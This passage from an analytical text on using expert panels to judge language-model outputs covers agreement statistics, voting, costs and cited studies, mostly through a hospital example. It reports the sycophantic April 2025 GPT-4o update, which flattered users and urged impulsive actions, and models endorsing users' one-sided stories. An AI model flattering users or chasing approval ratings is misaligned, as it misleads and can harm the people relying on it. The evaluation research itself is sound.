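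The team runs each prompt once per patient, with the same model and settings. Generating several summaries and showing the doctors the best one would test a different system from the one the hospital plans to use. The doctors compare the two summaries without labels and in random order, with the patient's notes beside them. They may still recognize the new prompt's summaries by their format, so the team should choose doctors who have not worked with either version.

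The team can keep the doctors from judging style by asking, "Which would you rather have when taking over this patient's care?" The doctors should be able to answer that there is no meaningful difference, and to rate the size of any difference they see. *PromptTailor* (2025), a study of a system that rewrites users' prompts, notes that its pairwise comparisons counted a marginally better response as a full win. Under that scoring, a prompt could win 80% of comparisons because its responses had slightly smoother sentences.

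Preferring one summary to another also doesn't show that it is fit for use, because the better of the two may still be dangerous. The doctors should therefore mark each summary separately for any error or omission that could harm the patient. The team can also run the LLM judge on the same pairs and compare its choices with the doctors' to learn how accurate the judge is on optimized summaries, without taking more of the doctors' time.

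Finally, the team writes down its decision rule before anyone sees a result. It might adopt the new prompt only if doctors prefer it in at least 60 of 100 pairs and it produces no more harmful summaries than the old one. Suppose the doctors prefer the new summaries in 66 pairs but mark seven new summaries and three old ones as potentially harmful. Under the rule, the team keeps the old prompt until a larger test shows that the new one is no more dangerous. A team that has spent weeks on the new prompt will be tempted to report the 66 and dismiss the seven, especially since chance could explain a difference that small. If the hospital tolerates at most one harmful summary in 100, the test hasn't shown that either prompt is fit to use.

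## Whether experts judge differently from crowds and ordinary readers

The third premise is that the panel's members can recognize quality. Developers usually try to ensure this by hiring experts, but the word covers several qualifications. For a psychiatric patient's summary, a psychiatrist is an expert in the subject and knows which details matter. A medical secretary who has checked hundreds of summaries against the notes is an expert in the rating task. The doctor on the next shift is an expert in a third sense, as a typical intended reader.

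One doctor might have all these qualifications for judging handover summaries. But if the hospital uses the same optimization loop to write letters for patients to take home, that doctor may have only some of the qualifications needed to judge the letters. Doctors could check the facts in them correctly and still misjudge whether patients would understand them.

### Credentials, instructions and tests

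People's own claims to expertise are weak evidence of it. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), 73 people read Reddit comments containing the word "they" and decided whether it meant a group, nobody in particular or one specific person. Crowd workers who called themselves experts in the English language got 68.5% of the answers right, compared with 69.0% for other crowd workers and 80.8% for local students. Everyone had read the same short explanation and worked through ten examples, so better instructions cannot explain the students' lead. The students may have known more about language or taken more care.

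Subject knowledge can matter less than clear instructions. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean classified texts from 14 published political science studies, for instance by deciding whether a passage was negative campaigning. All three were political science PhD students, but they were not specialists in all 14 topics. For five of the studies, they could compare some of their answers with those of the original coders or topic specialists. They found no systematic sign that the coders and specialists disagreed with them more than the three disagreed with one another.

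When the three students wrote clearer criteria for one study with a vague definition and classified the same texts again, their agreement, corrected for chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the texts a second time.

Practice at rating also raises agreement, though not always for a good reason. In *PO-EMO* (Haider, Eger and colleagues, 2020), students of linguistics and literature marked the emotions they felt when reading lines of poetry, and their kappa in the early batches was between 0.3 and 0.5. The researchers then told two students to follow agreed answers whenever they were in doubt, and kappa rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged the students to mark what they thought the others would mark. Such training helps if the agreed answers are right, but otherwise spreads mistakes.

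A test with known answers is more informative than a credential or a training session. For *LONGEVAL* (2023), Krishna, Bransom and colleagues needed people to check long summaries of science-fiction stories against the originals. They took clauses from accurate summaries and falsified half of them by swapping a name or inserting a "not". Crowd workers judged 62% of the clauses correctly and professional freelancers judged 90% correctly, while guessing would score 50%.

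The freelancers had worked in editing, writing and teaching, and noticing that the wrong character dies requires no specialist knowledge of science fiction. Their advantage was probably careful reading, which a developer can test for directly. Krishna and colleagues tested nine freelancers and hired only the six who scored at least 85%. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, and planted errors are often cruder than the ones a good model makes. But the method is still sound, and a developer can use it as easily with doctors as with freelancers.

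### The literary-writing experiment

Careful reading is enough to find a swapped name, but it doesn't settle which of two passages is better written. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked both experts and general readers to make that judgment.

The experts were 28 writers from leading graduate writing programmes in the United States. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, with three writers imitating each author. Each writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

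In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They trained each version further on that author's complete works, leaving out the passage that the writers had to imitate.

Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content, in random order and without labels, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation that was closer in style. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question. Together they made 10,920 judgments, including 1,440 by experts.

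Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI passage, the ratio compares the odds of choosing it with the odds of choosing its human rival:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 means readers preferred the AI passage. Squaring makes the ratios look more extreme than the choices behind them. For example, an odds ratio of 0.13 means that readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The table gives the odds ratio, percentage and kappa for each group.

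| Text and question | Experts: odds ratio (AI share) | Experts: kappa | General readers: odds ratio (AI share) | General readers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 0.41 | 1.82 (57%) | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 (29%) | 0.58 | 1.06 (51%) | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 1.87 (58%) | 0.67 | 5.42 (70%) | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 (74%) | 0.54 | 16.65 (80%) | 0.26 |

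General readers judged the quality of prompted AI text to be slightly better than that of trained writers' work, while experts judged it to be much worse. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI passages, though general readers did so by a wider margin.

A second paper, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), has the same 28 experts, the same numbers of pairs (150 prompted and 90 fine-tuned) and the same expert kappas as the first, so it adds no independent evidence about how experts choose. It does present the results in a more familiar form, as the percentage of pairs won by majority vote among three experts. Human passages won on quality in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, and AI passages won in 62.2% of the fine-tuned ones.

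The second paper also examines the reasons readers had to give for their choices. Lay readers tended to praise text that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. Experts wrote more (an average of 126 words, against 79 for lay readers), quoted particular lines more often, and discussed the narrator's point of view or objected to a passage that explained too much.

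For these reasons, the experts are probably better judges of style. A reader who objects to Wallace's long sentences, for example, is not judging how well a passage matches his style. It is less clear that the experts are better judges of quality. They came from similar writing programmes, which teach similar ideas about good prose, and their peers wrote the human passages. That shared training could explain some of their agreement and some of their preference for human prose.

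### Why the experts changed their minds

The experts' reversal after fine-tuning has two plausible explanations, and they have different implications for anyone who relies on a panel.

The simpler explanation is that the writing improved. The prompted passages contained more clichés, and most readers would consider fewer clichés an improvement. The experts also agreed more about writing quality after fine-tuning, with kappa rising from 0.41 to 0.67, which supports this explanation. If fine-tuning had only removed the clues they relied on and left them guessing, their agreement should have fallen.

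The experts may instead have been marking down passages that showed signs of machine writing, which fine-tuning then removed. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, experts judged those with higher Pangram scores markedly worse, while general readers did not penalize them. Cliché density accounted for only 16.4% of the link between Pangram scores and expert judgments, and three measured features together accounted for about a quarter. The rest could reflect flaws in the writing that the researchers didn't measure, or a harmless style that the experts had learned to associate with chatbots.

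The readers weren't told which passages were AI-generated. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them they had sometimes preferred AI text, one said, "I thought I had a better grasp of the ability to distinguish AI writing". Another admitted looking mainly for readability and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more original one. Trained writers can evidently fall back on readability, as general readers do.

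Both explanations are probably partly right. The loss of telltale signs would explain why the experts stopped rejecting AI passages, but on its own it would produce an even split. The experts instead chose the fine-tuned passages 74% of the time for style, which is unsurprising because each model had trained on an author's complete works while the human imitators had 20 excerpts. Their preference on quality was much weaker, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%.

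The two conditions also differed in ways other than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned set covered 30 authors instead of 50, used one model instead of three, and contained only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human-written passages. In a cleaner test, an editor would remove only the clichés from the prompted passages, and researchers would then measure how much of the experts' dislike remained.

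If the writing improved, the panel was right both times, but if only the signs disappeared, its first verdict depended on something a developer can remove without improving the text. The same could happen at a hospital where doctors dislike a prompt's summaries because they all open with the same stock phrase. The doctors might approve the next prompt because it drops the phrase, even though its summaries have the same omissions. To guard against this, the team can ask the doctors to mark specific faults as well as choose a favourite, and then check whether those faults have become rarer.

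### Faults that ordinary raters miss

Asking raters about specific faults helps only if they can see those faults. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested this on emotional support, where a response can be pleasant to read without helping the user. Suppose someone writes that a friend ignored them at a party on purpose. A reply that this must have hurt offers comfort, but one saying that the friend clearly doesn't respect them accepts one side of a story the model cannot check. Chi and colleagues call this endorsement.

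GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist, and two LLM judges scored the responses. Both roles made the responses more comforting. As a friend, the model endorsed more and offered fewer alternative views of the situation, while as a therapist it did the reverse. It agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist.

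The researchers then showed a sample of the responses to 94 ordinary adults and two clinically trained raters. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the adults rated the friend's responses 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. This difference was well within the range the researchers had defined in advance as equivalent. A developer choosing between the two prompts by their helpfulness ratings would have no reason to prefer either and wouldn't learn that one takes the user's side more often.

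The adults also filled in a simplified version of the experts' checklist, so they were looking for endorsement. Their majority vote still caught only 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that both experts had marked, compared with 86% for comfort. When both experts agreed that endorsement was absent, the adults' majority agreed 86% of the time, so they were not marking responses at random.

With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The standard was also uncertain, because the two experts agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa = 0.40). Counting only the instances that both experts marked probably left the clearer ones, which makes the adults' misses more striking. The experts were better at recognizing endorsement, but this doesn't show that they knew whether it was appropriate. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed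 anyone, and they point out that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be appropriate.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) also suggests that experts and ordinary readers judge differently. It examined advice for victims of abuse such as stalking through a phone. Experts labelled 22 responses "perfect", but participants did not rate these as significantly more actionable than the others. The sample is small enough that the study could have missed a real difference. Still, if victims cannot tell complete safety advice from incomplete advice, they cannot check it themselves.

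The gap also appears outside emotional subjects. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers to classify 20 texts from each of their 14 studies under the same written rules. The crowd workers agreed with the three PhD students consistently less than the students agreed with one another. The students had an advantage because they had written the rules, but most of the 13 language models in the study agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, without that advantage. A crowd may therefore be worse at applying a written rule to ordinary text than the LLM judge it is supposed to check.

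### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Ordinary users liked the update, but OpenAI's own testers had doubts, and the company had to decide which group to follow. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it made the decision and why the decision went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a new training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Before release, OpenAI ran its automatic evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version while others kept the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

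OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". They are experts in the rating task because they know the company's written standard for how its models should behave. Some reported that the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good numbers and released the update, completing the rollout on April 25.

The new model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the previous version the next day, and later called the release "the wrong call".

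The testers had not named sycophancy, so this wasn't simply a case of managers ignoring experts who had spotted the danger. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its pre-release evaluations measured it, and it doesn't report asking the testers about it directly. If someone had asked whether the model agreed with users when it shouldn't, the testers might have been able to give a specific reason to delay the release rather than express a vague unease.

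The case is also a single example, and it became famous because it was a failure. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless, so nobody can calculate how much weight to give their unease.

The users' approval was weak evidence because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the update had trained the model to earn more of that kind of approval. Even if the users in the test had never rated anything used in the training, they shared the tastes that the model had been trained to satisfy, so they were only partly outside the training loop. The testers applied a different standard, so they had a better chance of noticing problems that didn't show up in the users' ratings.

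OpenAI has since said it will block a release over qualitative doubts even when the A/B tests look good. It had trusted the test results too much, and this is a sensible correction, provided that testers have to say what they think is wrong. Otherwise the company can't check whether their doubts are justified.

### What crowds do well

Ordinary raters can still be useful, because pooling enough judgments shrinks their random errors. If each crowd worker has a 62% chance of judging a clause correctly, as in Krishna's test, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of just under 30 workers would match the 90% accuracy of a single freelancer.

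Real errors are only partly independent, but pooling still helps. In Hartmann's pronoun study, the majority vote of all the annotators was right 86.2% of the time, while the better half averaged 78.5% individually. In Chi's results, two lay raters hardly agreed on how much endorsement a response contained, with a score of 0.08, but the average of about three lay raters agreed with the experts' average with a kappa of 0.41. The two experts agreed with each other about as well, at 0.40, although this comparison favors the crowd because averages are steadier than single ratings.

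In the poetry study, the crowd's agreement with the experts rose steadily as Haider and colleagues pooled more workers, from four up to ten. For sadness, it rose from 0.47 to 0.65. Across all the emotions, however, ten workers reached an average kappa of only 0.24 with the experts, compared with 0.70 between the experts themselves. Part of the gap reflects different conditions, since the experts had practised together and read whole poems while the crowd saw single stanzas. More workers might have narrowed the gap further, but pooling cannot recover a distinction that most workers cannot see.

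Pooling also requires that the raters are people. A crowd worker who pastes two texts into a chatbot and copies its answer is submitting an LLM's judgment as a human one, possibly from the same model that guided the optimization. To guard against this, Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded general readers whose written explanations appeared to come from AI, and Nakamura's team disabled copying and pasting.

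Sometimes the goal is to please ordinary readers, and experts misjudge what those readers like. A publisher of popular novels wants to know what the public will enjoy, and graduate writing students are a poor stand-in for the public. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. Those readers know what they like, even if a critic may think their taste is bad.

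Health advice raises both kinds of question. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), six experts assessed AI-written health counselling and rarely found it incorrect or harmful. But about a quarter of their 79 remarks criticized its tone as condescending, too direct or unsympathetic, and about half concerned its clarity. The experts were harsher than the users on tone and clarity. If users find the advice clear and kind, an expert's guess that they won't should carry little weight, but users' satisfaction is irrelevant when an expert says that the dose is wrong.

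For its handover summaries, the hospital should recruit doctors who take over patients' care, because they know the subject and are also the intended readers. Before they join the panel, it can test them by taking some accurate summaries, deleting an allergy from one and changing a dose in another, adding a few real mistakes from earlier model output, and giving them the summaries with the patients' notes. Candidates who miss most of the errors should not make the final decision, however senior they are. For the letters that patients take home, the hospital needs doctors to check the facts and patients to explain in their own words what the letter tells them to do. It should keep the two results separate, so that a letter every patient likes can still fail if one doctor finds a wrong dose.

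## What disagreement among experts means for the verdict

Doctors who read the same pair of summaries will sometimes choose differently, and the same doctor may choose differently a month later. Some variation is compatible with the argument for the panel, because its fourth premise is only that the panel's overall verdict is repeatable. Whether disagreement undermines that verdict depends on what the doctors disagree about and why.

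### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two doctors independently compare 100 pairs of summaries, each with one summary from the old prompt and one from the new.

| | Doctor B prefers new | Doctor B prefers old |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A prefers new | 50 | 15 |
| Doctor A prefers old | 15 | 20 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which they make the same choice, here 70%. Some of that would happen by luck. Each doctor prefers the new summary in 65% of pairs, so two people choosing at random at those rates would both pick the new summary 42.25% of the time and both pick the old one 12.25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 54.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the doctors achieve:

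kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.34

Kappa can be near zero even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two doctors mark 100 summaries as safe or unsafe. They both pass 92, and each fails four that the other passes. Raw agreement is 92%, but two people who each pass 96% of summaries at random would agree 92.3% of the time, so kappa is −0.04. If the doctors had instead agreed that 46 summaries were safe and 46 unsafe, and disagreed on the other eight, with each passing four, raw agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84.

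In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two experts in tax law used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the form of 28 summaries that a language model had written about issues in Italian court judgments. They gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. The average ratings show that kappa was low because almost every rating was a 5. The only exceptions were the 4s that one expert gave to four summaries and the other gave to two different ones.

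Piccioli and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC2, a coefficient designed to stay stable when most ratings are alike, which came to 0.98. The AC2 shows that the experts thought nearly all the summaries were well written, while the kappa shows no sign that they agreed about which ones were weaker. The 92% agreement offers some reassurance to a hospital that wants to know whether most of its summaries are acceptable, but one that wants the panel to find the unsafe ones should worry that the two doctors never objected to the same summary. Publishing the full two-by-two table lets readers see both the overall agreement and the lack of shared objections.

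### A verdict can be steadier than the choices behind it

The two doctors with a kappa of 0.34 disagree about 30 of the 100 pairs, but each prefers the new summary in 65. Their totals match because each doctor prefers the new summary in 15 of the 30 disputed pairs. The hospital adopts the new prompt if doctors prefer the new summary in at least 60 pairs, so it would reach the same verdict with either doctor alone.

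The reverse can also happen. Suppose two other doctors both prefer the new summary in 52 pairs and the old one in 38. In the remaining 10, only the first doctor prefers the new one. They agree on 90% of pairs, and their kappa is 0.80. But the first doctor prefers the new summary in 62 pairs and the second in 52, so the verdict depends on which of them the hospital asked. The hospital should therefore report each doctor's overall preference as well as kappa, because disagreements that all run in one direction don't cancel out.

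### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

The largest body of evidence on how medical experts disagree about AI text comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published for testing language models. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation and a model's response, then marked whether the response met one of 34 criteria. About 94% of the 29,511 cases were judged by exactly two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

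The researchers then divided the variance in the marks by source. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was unexplained.

The small share for physicians means few of them were much harsher or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a hospital is unlikely to fix its panel's disagreements by replacing one strict doctor. Better criteria may not fix them either. The criterion affected how often responses passed but explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed.

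The 81.8% remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between responses, because the statistical model has no term for the case itself. For example, both physicians may see that one response meets a criterion and another fails it. The disagreement rate allows a rough separation of the two. When two people give yes-or-no marks, the variance within cases is half their disagreement rate, which is about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so about 60% of it is disagreement between physicians judging the same case. Roughly another 20% is differences between cases that the physicians agree about and the criterion doesn't explain. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the whole remainder as noise, which overstates the noise, though disagreement is still the largest part.

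The terms "pattern noise" and "occasion noise" come from *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Pattern noise is a person's own reaction to particular cases, and occasion noise is the same person's variation from day to day. The HealthBench data can't separate them, because no physician judged the same case twice. Occasion noise could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked twice at breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

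Medical specialty didn't explain the disagreement either. None of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed, and physicians judging cases in their own specialty disagreed about as often as those judging cases outside it. The second finding is weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received.

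The 2.4% attributed to the physician measures only general leniency, which is the most important gap for the hospital. A doctor who always favours shorter summaries is neither strict nor lenient overall, so that preference would be counted in the unexplained remainder. If the hospital compared a prompt that produces short summaries with one that produces long ones, the preference would bias all of that doctor's choices toward the shorter ones.

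### Borderline cases and missing information

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on those in between. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases in the group with the highest pass rates, above 94%, and on 38.5% in the group that passed less than half the time. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a response can't have a pass rate near 50% unless some marks differ. When the researchers left each case out of its own quality score, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variance. In a study they cite, pathologists' agreement on breast biopsies was similarly lower for borderline abnormalities, at 48% compared with 75.3% overall.

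A panel will therefore tend to disagree more when the two prompts are close in quality. As the hospital's prompt improves, successive versions may differ only slightly, and the doctors may agree less even though they are judging as carefully as before. Adding some terrible summaries would raise the agreement figure without making the panel better at choosing between the two prompts, just as adding bad responses inflated the correlation for Landesberg's LLM judge.

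Missing information has a clearer remedy. A separate group of physicians had already classified the kind of uncertainty in the conversations for 8,526 cases. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the uncertainty came at least partly from missing context or ambiguous phrasing. They disagreed on 13.4% where it came only from genuine medical ambiguity, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty.

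This is surprising, because genuine ambiguity seems the most natural reason for doctors to disagree. A likely explanation is that doctors can agree on how to handle a question that medicine hasn't settled. If nobody knows the best length of treatment, two doctors may both want the summary to include the plan and the uncertainty about it. But if a summary includes an instruction to restart a blood thinner and not the reason the patient stopped taking it, one doctor may assume a routine operation and approve while another assumes a serious bleed and objects, a disagreement the patient's notes would quickly settle.

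The evidence is only correlational. Conversations with missing context may differ from the rest in other ways, including which criteria apply to them, and the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement. Supplying the notes takes little effort and is still worth doing, but the hospital should expect plenty of disagreement to remain.

### How explicit criteria produce agreement

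Experts can agree almost perfectly when the question leaves them little to decide. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November, three experts independently graded AI-produced reports, spreadsheets and other professional work on 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced what. They marked each criterion as passed or failed, and any two of them agreed 99.8% of the time. Almost a third of the marks were fails, so the agreement wasn't a result of nearly everything passing, and a multi-rater kappa was 0.996. On GDPval, an earlier benchmark of professional work, experts chose between whole pieces of work and agreed only 71% of the time.

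Singh and colleagues say that the graders' 99.8% agreement is to be expected, because the criteria specify objective checks such as a computed value, an allowed tolerance or a required field. Experts had already done the difficult judging before grading began. For each task, one expert spent three to eight hours assembling the files, solving the problem and writing the criteria, and a second expert reviewed the result. The agreement shows that graders apply the finished criteria consistently, but not that another expert would have written the same criteria. If the expected value in a criterion were wrong, three careful graders could all enforce the mistake.

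The study also covers only the more heavily weighted criteria, and an LLM judge agreed with the experts on 96.2% of them. A team that can write criteria this explicit has the least need for a panel, because software can do most of the checking.

Putting a criterion in writing doesn't ensure that experts will agree on whether an answer meets it. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and had pairs of physicians review the new criteria. Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria as written. But when the physicians judged whether a model's responses met the criteria, they agreed on only 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51.

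The same experts can agree much more on one kind of judgment than on another, even when they judge the same texts. For a German benchmark of medical questions, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, showed physicians each question with a reference answer and five answers from language models. All ten members of the panel judged 200 of the questions, and two judged each of the other 3,600. The physicians agreed fairly well on whether the answers were correct, with an average kappa of 0.61, but their agreement on whether a question was easy, medium or hard was only 0.21 on a similar measure. A hospital therefore has to measure its doctors' agreement on the specific judgment it will ask them to make, rather than describe them as reliable in general.

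### When experts have no answer key

Research proposals are even harder to judge, since nobody knows yet which ones will turn out well. For *TASTE*, an Anthropic benchmark from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals from 1 to 5. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

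Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues then looked for the preferences that others were most likely to share. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. The final benchmark also required a gap of at least two points between the scores. Human experts have an estimated accuracy of 77% on its 92 pairs of proposals.

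"Accuracy" here means agreement with another researcher, since there is no independent record of which proposal was better. For many pairs, no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

Both figures describe the easiest choices, where at least one expert was sure and saw a large difference. Quoting 77% as experts' general ability to pick the better proposal would ignore the 53%.

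For all preferences together, agreement with the other pair was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before. Agreement improved only among the strongly confident preferences, where it had been 59% before discussion. That improvement rests on 58 comparisons, 30 of which came from a single researcher whose agreement rose by just two points. Still, comparing the pair with researchers outside the conversation was a good way to test whether they had learned anything, because two people who have just talked may agree with each other because one gave way.

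### Noise, vague questions and legitimate differences

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to classify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 11% came from confusing text or uncertainty about how closely a proposal had to answer its prompt. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how widely a technique would work. In 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. The rest had other causes.

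These causes help explain why people hold three positions on what to do about disagreement. One is to treat it as noise and average it away. This makes sense for misreadings, because there is a right answer and people are unlikely to misread the same sentence in the same way. It makes less sense when the differences are stable. In TASTE, averaging a strongly confident researcher's original scores with their partner's gave 57% agreement with the other pair, compared with 59% without averaging, although the samples were small.

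Others see disagreement as a sign of a vague question. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2015 paper by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, *Truth Is a Lie*, which attributes disagreement partly to ambiguous material and incomplete guidelines. The effect of missing context in HealthBench supports this view, as does the rise in agreement when Nakamura's team clarified a definition. But a team may make its question so precise that it no longer covers what matters. For example, doctors would agree almost perfectly on whether a summary has a heading for allergies, but a summary with nothing under that heading would pass.

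Others hold that some disagreement is legitimate and that evaluators should report it. Valerio Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that evaluation should model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. Suppose surgeons prefer the new prompt's short summaries, while doctors who treat elderly patients prefer the old prompt's full medication histories. A 60 to 40 vote for the new prompt would hide that it is worse for the elderly patients' ward, where the hospital could use a different prompt. This approach is less suited to factual disagreements. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, one of them is wrong.

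The hospital can test which position applies to each disagreement. It can show each doctor some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, in the opposite order. If doctors often change their minds, much of the disagreement is noise, and more judgments will help. It can also add the missing notes or reword the question and see whether the doctors then agree. If they stand by their choices and give different reasons, the hospital should report the split and who was on each side.

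### What a majority vote adds

When experts have to settle on one answer, they usually vote. Philipp and colleagues brought in a third physician when the first two disagreed about an answer, and took the majority decision. The physicians never discussed their decisions.

The case for voting is a short calculation. If three graders are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. In general, if each grader is right with probability p:

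probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If five graders are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 83.7% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The gain comes entirely from graders making different mistakes, and optimization can increase shared errors if it favours text whose faults most readers overlook.

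Voting also lowers accuracy on cases that most graders get wrong. Suppose each doctor's 70% is an average over two kinds of summary. On 80 of every 100 summaries, each doctor is right 85% of the time. The other 20 leave out a drug that few doctors think to look for, and each doctor notices the omission only 10% of the time. Even if the errors are otherwise independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time on the ordinary summaries but catches fewer than 3% of the omissions. Voting therefore raises overall accuracy from 70% to 76% but catches fewer of the most dangerous mistakes.

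The hospital should not let two approvals outvote one objection when an error could harm a patient. Only 27% of the omissions would be noticed by at least one of the three doctors, so someone should check the notes whenever a doctor makes a specific objection. This will produce more false alarms, but checking whether a drug is in the notes takes far less time than treating a patient who didn't get it.

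### Why unanimity is not proof

If three graders are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are unanimous in 37% of cases, and their unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they are always unanimous but right only 70% of the time, the same as a single grader. The second panel's unanimous verdicts therefore deserve less trust than the first's, even though its members never disagree.

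Kappa measures agreement among the doctors, so it can't detect errors they all miss. The hospital should also check the panel's verdicts on summaries with known errors, like those it used to choose the doctors.

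## What a panel costs and how many judgments it needs

The fifth premise is that the panel makes enough judgments to rule out luck. Three doctors can compare summaries for ten patients in an afternoon, but detecting a small improvement can take hundreds of comparisons, each of which uses an expert's time.

### The cost of grading GDPval

OpenAI has published detailed figures on how much time that can be. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do professional work. They recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own jobs, in 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation then graded the models' work on five of its tasks, 220 in all. Each grader read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, though Grok's work occasionally included its name. The researchers counted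 how often each model's work beat a human professional's.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. A grader new to a task needed 109 minutes, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional needed to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues valued that review at $86, or about $47 an hour, based on the median wage in each occupation. They note that people this experienced probably cost more.

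The researchers collected three outputs per task from each model and had three people grade each output. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. At one hour and $47 per comparison, grading one model would cost about $93,000, and grading all seven models in the study about $650,000.

Two experts who graded the same work agreed only 71% of the time. This measure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so people choosing at random between a win, a tie and a loss would score 56%. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five points below the rate between experts. The automated grader agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, and it could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

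### What experts charge

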